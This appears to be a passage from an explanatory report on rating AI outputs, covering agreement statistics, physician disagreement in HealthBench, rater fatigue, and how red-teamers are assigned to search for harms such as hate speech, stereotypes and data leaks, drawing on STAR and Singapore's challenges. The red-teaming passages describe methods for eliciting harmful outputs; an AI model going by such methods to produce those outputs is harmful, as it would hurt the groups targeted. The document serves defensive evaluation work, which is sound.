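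If those three variances are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, the ICC is 0.4. The variance between raters comes from some people consistently scoring more harshly than others. Leaving it out raises the ICC to 0.5, which measures only how well raters agree on the ranking. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses the ICC to make this distinction, because a developer can correct a rater's constant bias but not a disagreement about which output is better.

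| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, verdicts such as approve or reject | Cohen's kappa, reported with percent agreement |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Several raters who each saw only some of the outputs | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores that the developer will average | ICC |

All of these measures except percent agreement fall when the outputs are very similar. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' quality scores had an ICC of −0.15, although they differed by only 0.67 points on average. The outputs varied so little that the experts' disagreements outweighed the differences between outputs. The disagreement still mattered, because the two kinds of AI agent being compared differed by only 0.39 points.

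Percent agreement among three raters needs a careful definition. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three experts agreed on 92% of 336 multiple-choice questions, while alpha was only 0.34. The paper attributes the low alpha to the large effect of single responses with so few raters. But "at least two of three" is a lenient standard. Three people guessing at random would meet it 62.5% of the time with four options per question, and always with two.

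### How reliability grows with more raters

If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, such as a single-rater ICC, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the combined reliability is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 with three raters and 2/2.6 = 0.77 with five. Reaching 0.9 would take 14 raters.

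A developer should report the reliability figure that matches how it uses the ratings. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experts rated the same 24 counselling sessions, and the ICC was 0.53 for one rater and 0.82 for the average of four. If each output in the main dataset gets only one rating, the single-rater figure is the relevant one, even though it is lower.

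### What agreement can't show

Agreement statistics compare raters only with each other, so they can't detect a shared mistake. The Spearman–Brown formula would give a perfect reliability score to the average rating from the four non-experts who believed the myth about notice periods.

The developer still needs gold questions or a specialist's blind ratings to find out whether raters are competent. If generalists agree with each other on 90% of outputs but with the specialist on only 65%, their agreement with each other doesn't show that they are competent.

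Low agreement can have several causes:

- **Poor raters** tend to miss gold questions and contradict themselves when they see the same output twice.
- **Vague instructions** produce disagreement even among people who do well on gold questions. It is concentrated on particular questions and falls when the developer rewrites them.
- **Real differences** persist after a rewrite. Each rater is consistent and can explain the verdict.

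The developer can tell these apart only if it calculates agreement separately for each question. *MATRI* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for maternal health, does this for 59 answers rated by up to three experts. Weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for how well the answer fitted local conditions and only 0.14 for the quality of communication. An overall average would have made agreement on correctness look lower than it was.

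Small samples make such comparisons uncertain. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated 60 items. Their kappa was 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user and 0.40 on a quality labeled "Endorse". The 95% interval for the 0.40 ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so their agreement on "Endorse" could have been close to chance or fairly good.

### How far HealthBench's physicians agreed

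HealthBench is OpenAI's 2025 test of how well AI models answer health questions. Its panel had 262 physicians from 60 countries, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). They wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations (*ClinConsensus*, 2026), with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might require a reply to tell the user to seek emergency care.

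Physicians also judged for themselves whether some responses met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each combination of response and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

Neither HealthBench's 77.5% agreement nor GDPval's 70.8% is corrected for chance, so the higher figure may not mean better agreement. HealthBench's physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people guessing at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives HealthBench a kappa of roughly 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a range of 55% to 75% from OpenAI's paper, which probably reflects a different measure of agreement.

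The public data identify physicians only by code, so it is hard to tell how well they were matched to cases. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model label each conversation with a specialty, then treated the most common label among a physician's cases as that physician's specialty. On average, only about 42% of a physician's cases had that label, so either many physicians graded outside their field or the labels are crude.

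Physicians disagreed about as often inside their inferred specialty as outside it. This is weak evidence against matching by specialty, because the guesses about each physician's specialty may be too rough to detect an effect, as Borgohain and Mariathas warn. Even a better test of this kind would measure how often physicians agree, not how accurate their ratings are.

Harsh or lenient graders explained little. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more:

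| Type of conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

A developer can give graders the context they need, or ask them whether the response should have requested it. The gain may be modest, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

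Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in physicians' judgement by treating all the variance they attribute to individual cases, 81.8% of the total, as noise. Their model has no term for the quality of a response, so that figure also includes differences between good and bad responses that physicians agreed on. Physicians split on about 22% of pairs of judgements, which means disagreement within cases still makes up roughly 60% of the total variance. Some of that disagreement may come from physicians who would contradict themselves on a second reading, but nobody graded the same case twice, so this can't be checked.

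*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's successor test, relies on more discussion between physicians. At least three physicians wrote and settled the scoring criteria for each example over three phases. This should remove vague criteria, but the final version doesn't show where the physicians first disagreed.

OpenAI also had physicians from the matching specialty write their own answers, with unlimited time and web access. Their answers scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. A specialist's low score could mean that the answer was poor, or that it was good but left out points that earn credit under the criteria.

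Agreement figures from the older test may also go out of date. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight recent models on HealthBench and found little difference between their scores. If most responses are now similarly good, physicians will face more close calls, and their agreement could fall without any drop in their skill.

### Psychiatrists with different ideas of a good reply

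Some expert disagreement comes from different professional philosophies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They used the same calibrated rubric, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality.

The ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the paper's minimum acceptable value of 0.40. On one aspect alpha was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than expected by chance. Their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong rating could do the most damage, and least about ADHD.

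In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging their scores produces a compromise that matches none of these approaches. A reply that refers a suicidal user straight to a hotline might get a 5 from one psychiatrist and a 2 from another, and training on the average of 3.5 would teach the model that the reply is mediocre.

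They conclude that a larger panel would not resolve the disagreement. That is right if the goal is one correct verdict, but a larger panel would show how common each approach is, which three people cannot. The low ICCs may also be partly due to the responses themselves, because four capable chatbots may have produced few clearly bad ones.

If the developer wants the ratings to follow its own policy on crisis messages, it can write the policy into the instructions and ask psychiatrists to apply it, which is Coyne's extension role. If it wants to know what psychiatrists think, it should keep their separate scores.

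### Comparing groups that rate different outputs

Sending each output to specialists makes individual ratings better but makes scores harder to compare across subjects. Suppose cardiologists give a model's cardiology answers an average of 4.2 out of 7, and lawyers give its legal answers an average of 5.2. The model may be worse at cardiology, or the cardiologists may rate more harshly.

More ratings of the same kind can't settle it. In a simple model,

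rating = quality of the output + leniency of the group + random error

If every cardiology answer were one point better and the cardiologists one point harsher, all the ratings would stay the same. This makes rankings of subjects unreliable, along with any decision based on them about where the model needs work. Comparisons within a subject are still safe, because a harsh group marks down the old and new versions of a model equally.

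Pooling subjects can also inflate the ICC. If a harsh group rates all the cardiology answers, the formula counts the group's lower scores as a real difference between outputs. The developer should therefore calculate reliability within each subject.

To separate leniency from quality, both groups have to rate some of the same outputs. Suppose they share 30, on which the cardiologists average 4.6 and the lawyers 5.3. The cardiologists then appear to be 0.7 points harsher, which leaves only 0.3 of the original one-point gap for quality. If a single rating has a random error of about one point, and one person from each group rates each shared output, the difference between the groups has a 95% margin of

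1.96 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.5 points

The remaining 0.3 could therefore be chance. With 200 shared outputs, the margin would be 0.2. Several people from each group should take part, because any one cardiologist may be unusually strict compared with the rest.

Choosing the shared outputs is difficult, since lawyers can't judge cardiology. Linking neighbouring fields is safer than having both groups rate holiday emails, because someone who is lenient about emails may be strict about drug doses. Cardiologists and general physicians can both rate common heart questions, general physicians and pharmacists can both rate drug questions, and an occupational physician who knows employment law can connect medicine to law. Errors accumulate along such a chain, so two links with a margin of 0.5 each give a combined margin of about 0.7.

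Individual raters within a subject need the same overlap. In another counselling dataset from *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges*, four experts divided 53 sessions between them and had only six in common. On those six, pairs of experts gave the same overall score 42% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time, but alpha was 0.24 because the sessions were so alike. Six similar sessions are too few to tell a harsh expert from one who got weaker sessions. *MATRI* has a better design, in which all three experts rated 31% of the answers and two of them rated another 42%.

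### Removing inconsistent raters

Cleaning up ratings by dropping people who contradict themselves can change the verdicts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts.

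Inconsistency here doesn't mean giving different scores to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if the rater's scores were grouped at random

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half made the verdicts stricter as well as less variable.

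It isn't clear that filtering out inconsistent raters improved the ratings. A rater who scores every privacy prompt near 20 and every violent one near 90 has very low inconsistency. A rater who separates mild from serious prompts within each theme has higher inconsistency but may be reading more carefully. PluriHarms has no verified answers that could show which rater is better. On a question of values, the filter may also remove people whose views the panel was meant to represent.

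The size of the effect is uncertain too. An appendix describes a simulation with five raters per prompt, in which 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent raters took part and 11 flipped when only the less consistent ones did. It doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If there were about 150 prompts, the two counts added together would give that percentage, and removing the less consistent raters would have flipped about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

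Showing a rater the same output twice is a more direct test of consistency. The paper recommends making about 5% to 8% of each person's outputs repeats, placing each repeat at least 20 outputs after the original, and showing each person 15 to 20 repeats in total. Adding 5% to a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each costs $250. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for a rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time is about 18 percentage points, which is narrow enough to spot someone answering at random but too wide to rank ordinary raters. The paper also recommends an "unsure" option that carries no penalty.

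### Raters whose judgement shifts during the work

Raters can also change in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who rate distressing material for long periods may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. This is a hypothesis, and the paper presents no data from raters. Its evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

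They use invented figures to show why a large workforce wouldn't cancel the effect. Suppose strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting reply from 50% to 65%, and 20% of ratings come from people under strain. The overall preference then rises to

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 53%

The share of ratings favouring the comforting reply stays at 53% however many ratings the developer collects. A reward model that fits this share exactly scores that reply about 0.12 higher, and training then favours such replies. Correlation between raters who share an office also reduces the evidence, as correlated mistakes do. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

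Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest testing the hypothesis with ordinary records. Timestamps show the length of a session and its breaks, and a rater's recent outputs show how much distressing material that person has just read. The hypothesis gains support if preferences drift with these measures after allowing for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, and loses support if they stay stable.

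Their detailed plan would instead measure how comforting the replies of publicly available models are on 200 prompts. This could reveal a pattern in the models but not its cause, as they acknowledge. A company with its own rating records can run a more direct test by giving raters the same few pairs early and late in a shift, and by randomising when the distressing material appears. With the invented figures above, comparing strained raters with rested ones would take about 170 independent ratings from each group. Detecting the three-point shift in the overall average would take about 4,350 from each of two periods, so it is worth recording the conditions under which people worked.

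### An audit of the whole job

An audit should break its figures down by subject, since a good overall figure can hide a failure in a small subject. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are on Polish employment law. If only 20 of those have full coverage but all the other 950 outputs do, overall coverage is 97% while coverage of Polish employment law is 40%. The developer should also recalculate coverage using raters' expertise scores from the end of the job, because the scores used for the assignment may have been too high.

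Time per output needs a realistic minimum. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word responses takes four minutes, so a rater who submits a comparison after one minute can't have read both in full.

| Check | Warning sign | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by subject | One subject far below the rest | Too few qualified raters, or missing tags |
| Worst-served outputs | The 20 lowest combined scores are mostly on one topic, or below the minimum | An assignment that sacrificed unusual outputs |
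| Gold accuracy by rater and subject | Lower than the score used for the assignment | Overrated raters, or a wrong answer key if strong raters miss the same question |
| Skips | Almost none on specialist outputs | Pay, time limits or rules that push people to guess |
| Skips | Many on outputs that similar raters handle easily | Raters avoiding tedious work |
| Time per output | Shorter than the reading time | Careless rating or use of a chatbot |
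| Repeat consistency | Different verdicts on the same output | Guessing, unclear questions or no settled opinion |
| Repeat consistency, early and late in a shift | Many raters change in the same direction | Fatigue, strain or a change in the instructions |
| Agreement by question | Low on one question despite good gold accuracy | Vague wording or real differences of opinion |
| Scores on shared outputs | One group consistently lower | A harsh group that makes its subject look weak |

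## Assigning red-teamers to areas of risk

Red-teamers look for bad outputs that don't exist yet, so a developer can't tag each output and find someone qualified to judge it. The developer has to give each person an area to search instead. An area can combine a kind of harm, a language, a group of people who might be affected and a type of use, such as wrong legal advice in Polish for someone who fears being fired.

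A red-teamer has to make the model misbehave and then recognise that it has. Suppose a skilled attacker who knows no employment law has a 60% chance of getting a chatbot to give a wrong answer about dismissal in a day's work, but only a 30% chance of recognising that it is wrong. The chance of a reported fault is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. A lawyer who is new to red-teaming might have a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer and a 90% chance of recognising it, so the chance of a reported fault is 27%. If the attacker questions the chatbot and the lawyer reads the conversations, the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

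### A grid of harms and languages

Suppose eight people have six hours each to search for four kinds of harm in three languages. All of them read English, three also read Polish, and two others also read Vietnamese. Left to choose for themselves, they might spend their 48 hours like this:

| Hours spent | English | Polish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Leaks of private data | 10 | 2 | 1 |
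| Wrong medical advice | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong legal advice | 5 | 1 | 0 |

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) presents a red-teaming method developed at Google. It warns that red-teamers given open-ended instructions drift towards faults that are familiar or easy to exploit. Rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse.

To see what the drift costs, suppose each cell of the grid contains one serious fault, and h hours of searching find it with probability

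1 − e^(−0.5h)

With the hours in the table, the team would find about 7 of the 12 faults on average. A minimum of three hours per cell would take up 36 hours and leave 12 for the team to use as it chooses. Even if the team used all 12 on English, it would find about 10 faults. The first hour on Vietnamese legal advice raises the chance of finding the fault there by 39 percentage points, while the fifteenth hour on English hate speech raises it by less than a tenth of a point.

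The minimums also need to be checked against the hours available. The four Vietnamese cells require 12 hours, which is all the time the two Vietnamese readers have, so if one reader fell ill, half of that column would go unsearched. Dangerous areas should also have a higher minimum. At this rate, a 95% chance of finding the fault takes six hours. The rate of 0.5 is invented, but a developer could estimate a real one by having people search an older model with known faults.

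Bonus points for breadth are a weaker tool than minimum hours. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a grid that the Singapore government agency used to test four models for cultural bias. At the in-person event in 2024, 54 people from nine countries looked for five categories of bias, first in English and then in a regional language. They earned extra points for covering most of the categories, but still flagged 570 responses for gender bias and only 198 in the category for biases unique to one country. IMDA counted flagged responses rather than hours, so part of that gap may exist because gender bias was easier to elicit.

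According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), the 2026 event gave more than 80 people from 14 countries half of a three-hour session to work on seven tasks in English and half to work on the same tasks in their own country's language. The points for each task fell as more people solved it, which gave everyone else a reason to try a different task.

### Cells where nobody found anything

A cell with no reported faults may be safe, or nobody may have searched it properly. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that a cell contains a serious fault. If the team then finds nothing, the chance that there is one depends on the search:

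| Search of the cell | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One hour | 38% |
| Three hours | 18% |
| Fourteen hours | 0.1% |
| Fourteen hours, by people who can't recognise the fault | 50% |

A summary would show zero faults for all five cells. The developer should therefore record the hours spent on each cell, who searched it and who judged the results, and mark any cells that no one searched.

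The record should also include the instructions given to red-teamers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from looking for any harmful behaviour to looking for a single named risk. They argue that finding few harms in an area partly reflects the instructions, and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that red-teamers were never asked to look for.

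### How STAR generates its assignments

A grid of harms and languages leaves a lot out. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study of how practitioners build red-teaming datasets, concludes that practitioners tend to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. But adding five types of use and eight affected groups to the 12-cell grid would produce 480 cells, and testing each one for three hours would take 1,440 hours.

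STAR deals with this by drawing combinations at random. A program fills in a template, so that each red-teamer receives instructions with up to five parts:

- a rule from the safety policy that the model should be made to break
- how hard to push: low, medium or high
- a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer chooses before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group defined by race, gender or both

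One conversation in each of 480 cells would reveal little about any single cell, but it would give the developer 160 conversations per language and 60 per group, enough to compare languages or groups. Comparing every group in every language is harder because each of those 24 combinations has only 20 conversations. Weidinger and colleagues note that the sample for such comparisons has to grow with the product of the numbers of values. They also stopped at five parts because people can keep only so many instructions in mind.

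In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations in English with one model. They spent 1,614 hours attacking it, and the judges spent 1,622 hours on the results, so a developer who budgets only for the attackers may plan for about half the hours needed.

The random combinations showed that the model produced hate speech and stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender more readily than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this pattern.

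Weidinger and colleagues also claim that STAR covers its target area better than earlier exercises. They placed conversations from STAR, an Anthropic dataset and a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference on one map, then divided it into 20 clusters by subject. About a quarter of STAR's conversations fell in the cluster on gender bias and another 16% in the one on racism. The instructions targeted these subjects, so this is good evidence that they steered the red-teamers. The evidence is weaker for the claim that STAR's conversations were no more bunched together than those in the other datasets, because the researchers judged this by looking at the map, and the exercises used different models and people.

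### Matching people to the groups concerned

STAR sent conversations about medicine to medical professionals and those about public affairs to fact-checkers. If an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group normally judged the conversation. For comparison, the researchers also had people outside the group judge some of these conversations.

| Share judged to break the rule | Members of the group | Outsiders |
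|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. For the two rules combined, Weidinger and colleagues give 45% for members, but for outsiders they give 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Even 39% is odd, since the outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule and pooling the two should give 41%. The separate figures for each rule are safer to use. However, only 17% of the conversations were judged by both members and outsiders, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the conversations themselves.

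Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often accepted a response because it contained a refusal or a disclaimer. Members' higher rate of objections doesn't prove that they judged more accurately, since there was no verified answer. One reason to give them the decision is Coyne's authority role, since they are the people the hate speech would hurt.

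Matching attackers to the group they targeted made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. Members and outsiders each carried out about half of the attacks on a group. Members got the model to break the assigned rule 26% of the time, and outsiders 29%. Neither this difference nor the difference in how often they got it to break any rule was statistically significant. If members are scarce, a developer should save their time for judging. This also spares them from writing abuse about their own group, but they still have to read it, so they need to be able to opt out.

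Recruitment shortages can limit matching. STAR recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than planned, and fewer attacks targeted those groups because there were too few people to judge the attacks.

### Arbitrating disagreements

Two people judged each STAR conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their answers. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. This arbitrator had to meet the same matching requirements. The researchers kept all three ratings.

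Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. But they read the explanations before giving their own verdict, so a persuasive judge could have swayed them.

The judges' agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. Some disagreed because the rule was vague about, for example, whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it, and arbitration doesn't fix the rule's wording.

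### Choosing outside experts

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes choosing the areas of risk before choosing the red-teamers. OpenAI staff usually set the first priorities, because they know where the model is likely to have improved, which policies caused trouble before and how people will use the product. Ideally each area comes with a question about who or what might harm whom. The outside experts can then narrow the list or add to it.

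The mix of red-teamers OpenAI recruits depends on the model. For GPT-4, it gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, while misleading pictures and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI also considers red-teamers' languages, location, age, gender and education, and it recruits academic groups and specialist firms as well as individuals. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access can give red-teamers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, so a developer should ask about these interests before inviting them.

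Singapore's organisers left more of the choice to each country. In 2024, partner institutes helped to find experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, who voted on the biases that mattered most in their own countries. India added caste, and South Korea added physical appearance. Few of these experts specialised in AI, so the organisers trained them to use the testing platform and gave them sample scenarios. Choosing people who could recognise bias and then training them to test for it makes sense, because learning to test a chatbot takes far less time than learning how prejudice works in a particular country.

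This kind of selection will probably get harder. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve at advanced subjects, people will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an output is.

### Separating the attacker from the judge

Once a red-teamer has produced a conversation, the developer can assign it to qualified raters like any other output. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises range from those with a single role to those that separate prompting, judging and reporting.

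The Singapore results show why it is useful to have a second person check the responses that red-teamers flag. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses flagged at the 2024 event, and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged in a later online round. If the annotators were right, red-teamers overcounted by about two-thirds both times. They had an incentive to flag doubtful cases, since each accepted response earned points.

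Separate judges can differ in leniency, though. Annotators agreed with the red-teamers on 67% of flagged responses in regional languages and 49% in English. IMDA takes this, with caveats, as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but the percentages don't measure how often the models failed. IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English responses, while an annotator from each country judged the regional ones, so the regional annotators may have been more lenient towards red-teamers.

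In Singapore, the annotators saw only what red-teamers had flagged, so they never saw faults that the red-teamers didn't recognise, whereas STAR's judges read every conversation. A developer that can't afford to have every conversation read should at least send annotators a random sample of the unflagged ones.

The same person can attack and judge, as long as they do so in different conversations. At least 198 of STAR's 313 participants did both jobs, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. One person can also attack and judge the same conversation when a computer can verify the result. In Singapore's 2026 event, each simulated app contained a hidden piece of text, and a red-teamer who submitted it proved that the app leaked data. It is also reasonable for red-teamers to judge their own finds in early exploration, where a false alarm leads only to a second look. If only one available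 person knows the subject, the developer can record that person's verdict as provisional until it finds someone else who does.

Deciding what to do about a confirmed fault is a third job. At OpenAI, red-teamers usually document what they found and how risky they think it is. The company then decides whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if none does, whether to write one.

### Fixed areas or free exploration

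Fixed areas spread the search evenly and let a developer compare one exercise with the next, but somebody has to think of the areas beforehand. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, a fault that a grid of harms and languages could easily have left out.

STAR's map also included conversations that real users had flagged as undesirable. Of these, 30% were about advice and recommendations, but that cluster held only 1.3% of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of those from the two exercises with more open-ended instructions. Users may have flagged many of these replies for being unhelpful rather than harmful, but complaints are still an easy way to find new areas to search.

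Feffer and colleagues used AI attackers to compare broad and narrow areas of risk. Their instructions named a general kind of harm (broad), a subtype (intermediate) or one specific example (narrow), and they ran 22,500 attacks on five models. An AI judge rated 18.3% of attacks successful with broad instructions, 16.1% with intermediate ones and 17.3% with narrow ones. Narrow instructions did best for psychological harm and worst for physical harm and loss of autonomy. These differences are small, and a success rate doesn't measure coverage, because an attacker can succeed a hundred times by exploiting the same fault. People may also respond differently from AI attackers.

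Whether to assign red-teamers specific areas should depend on the stage of the work and on the person. Ahmad and colleagues give open-ended instructions when the aim is to discover new risks, and specify the areas for more structured tests. Weidinger and colleagues find that detailed instructions may make it hard for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest that specialists treat the instructions as starting points. The invented team of eight could keep its 36 fixed hours and spend the other 12 on exploration instead of more work on familiar English cells. The team would then add any new kind of fault it found to the next grid as a row with its own minimum hours.
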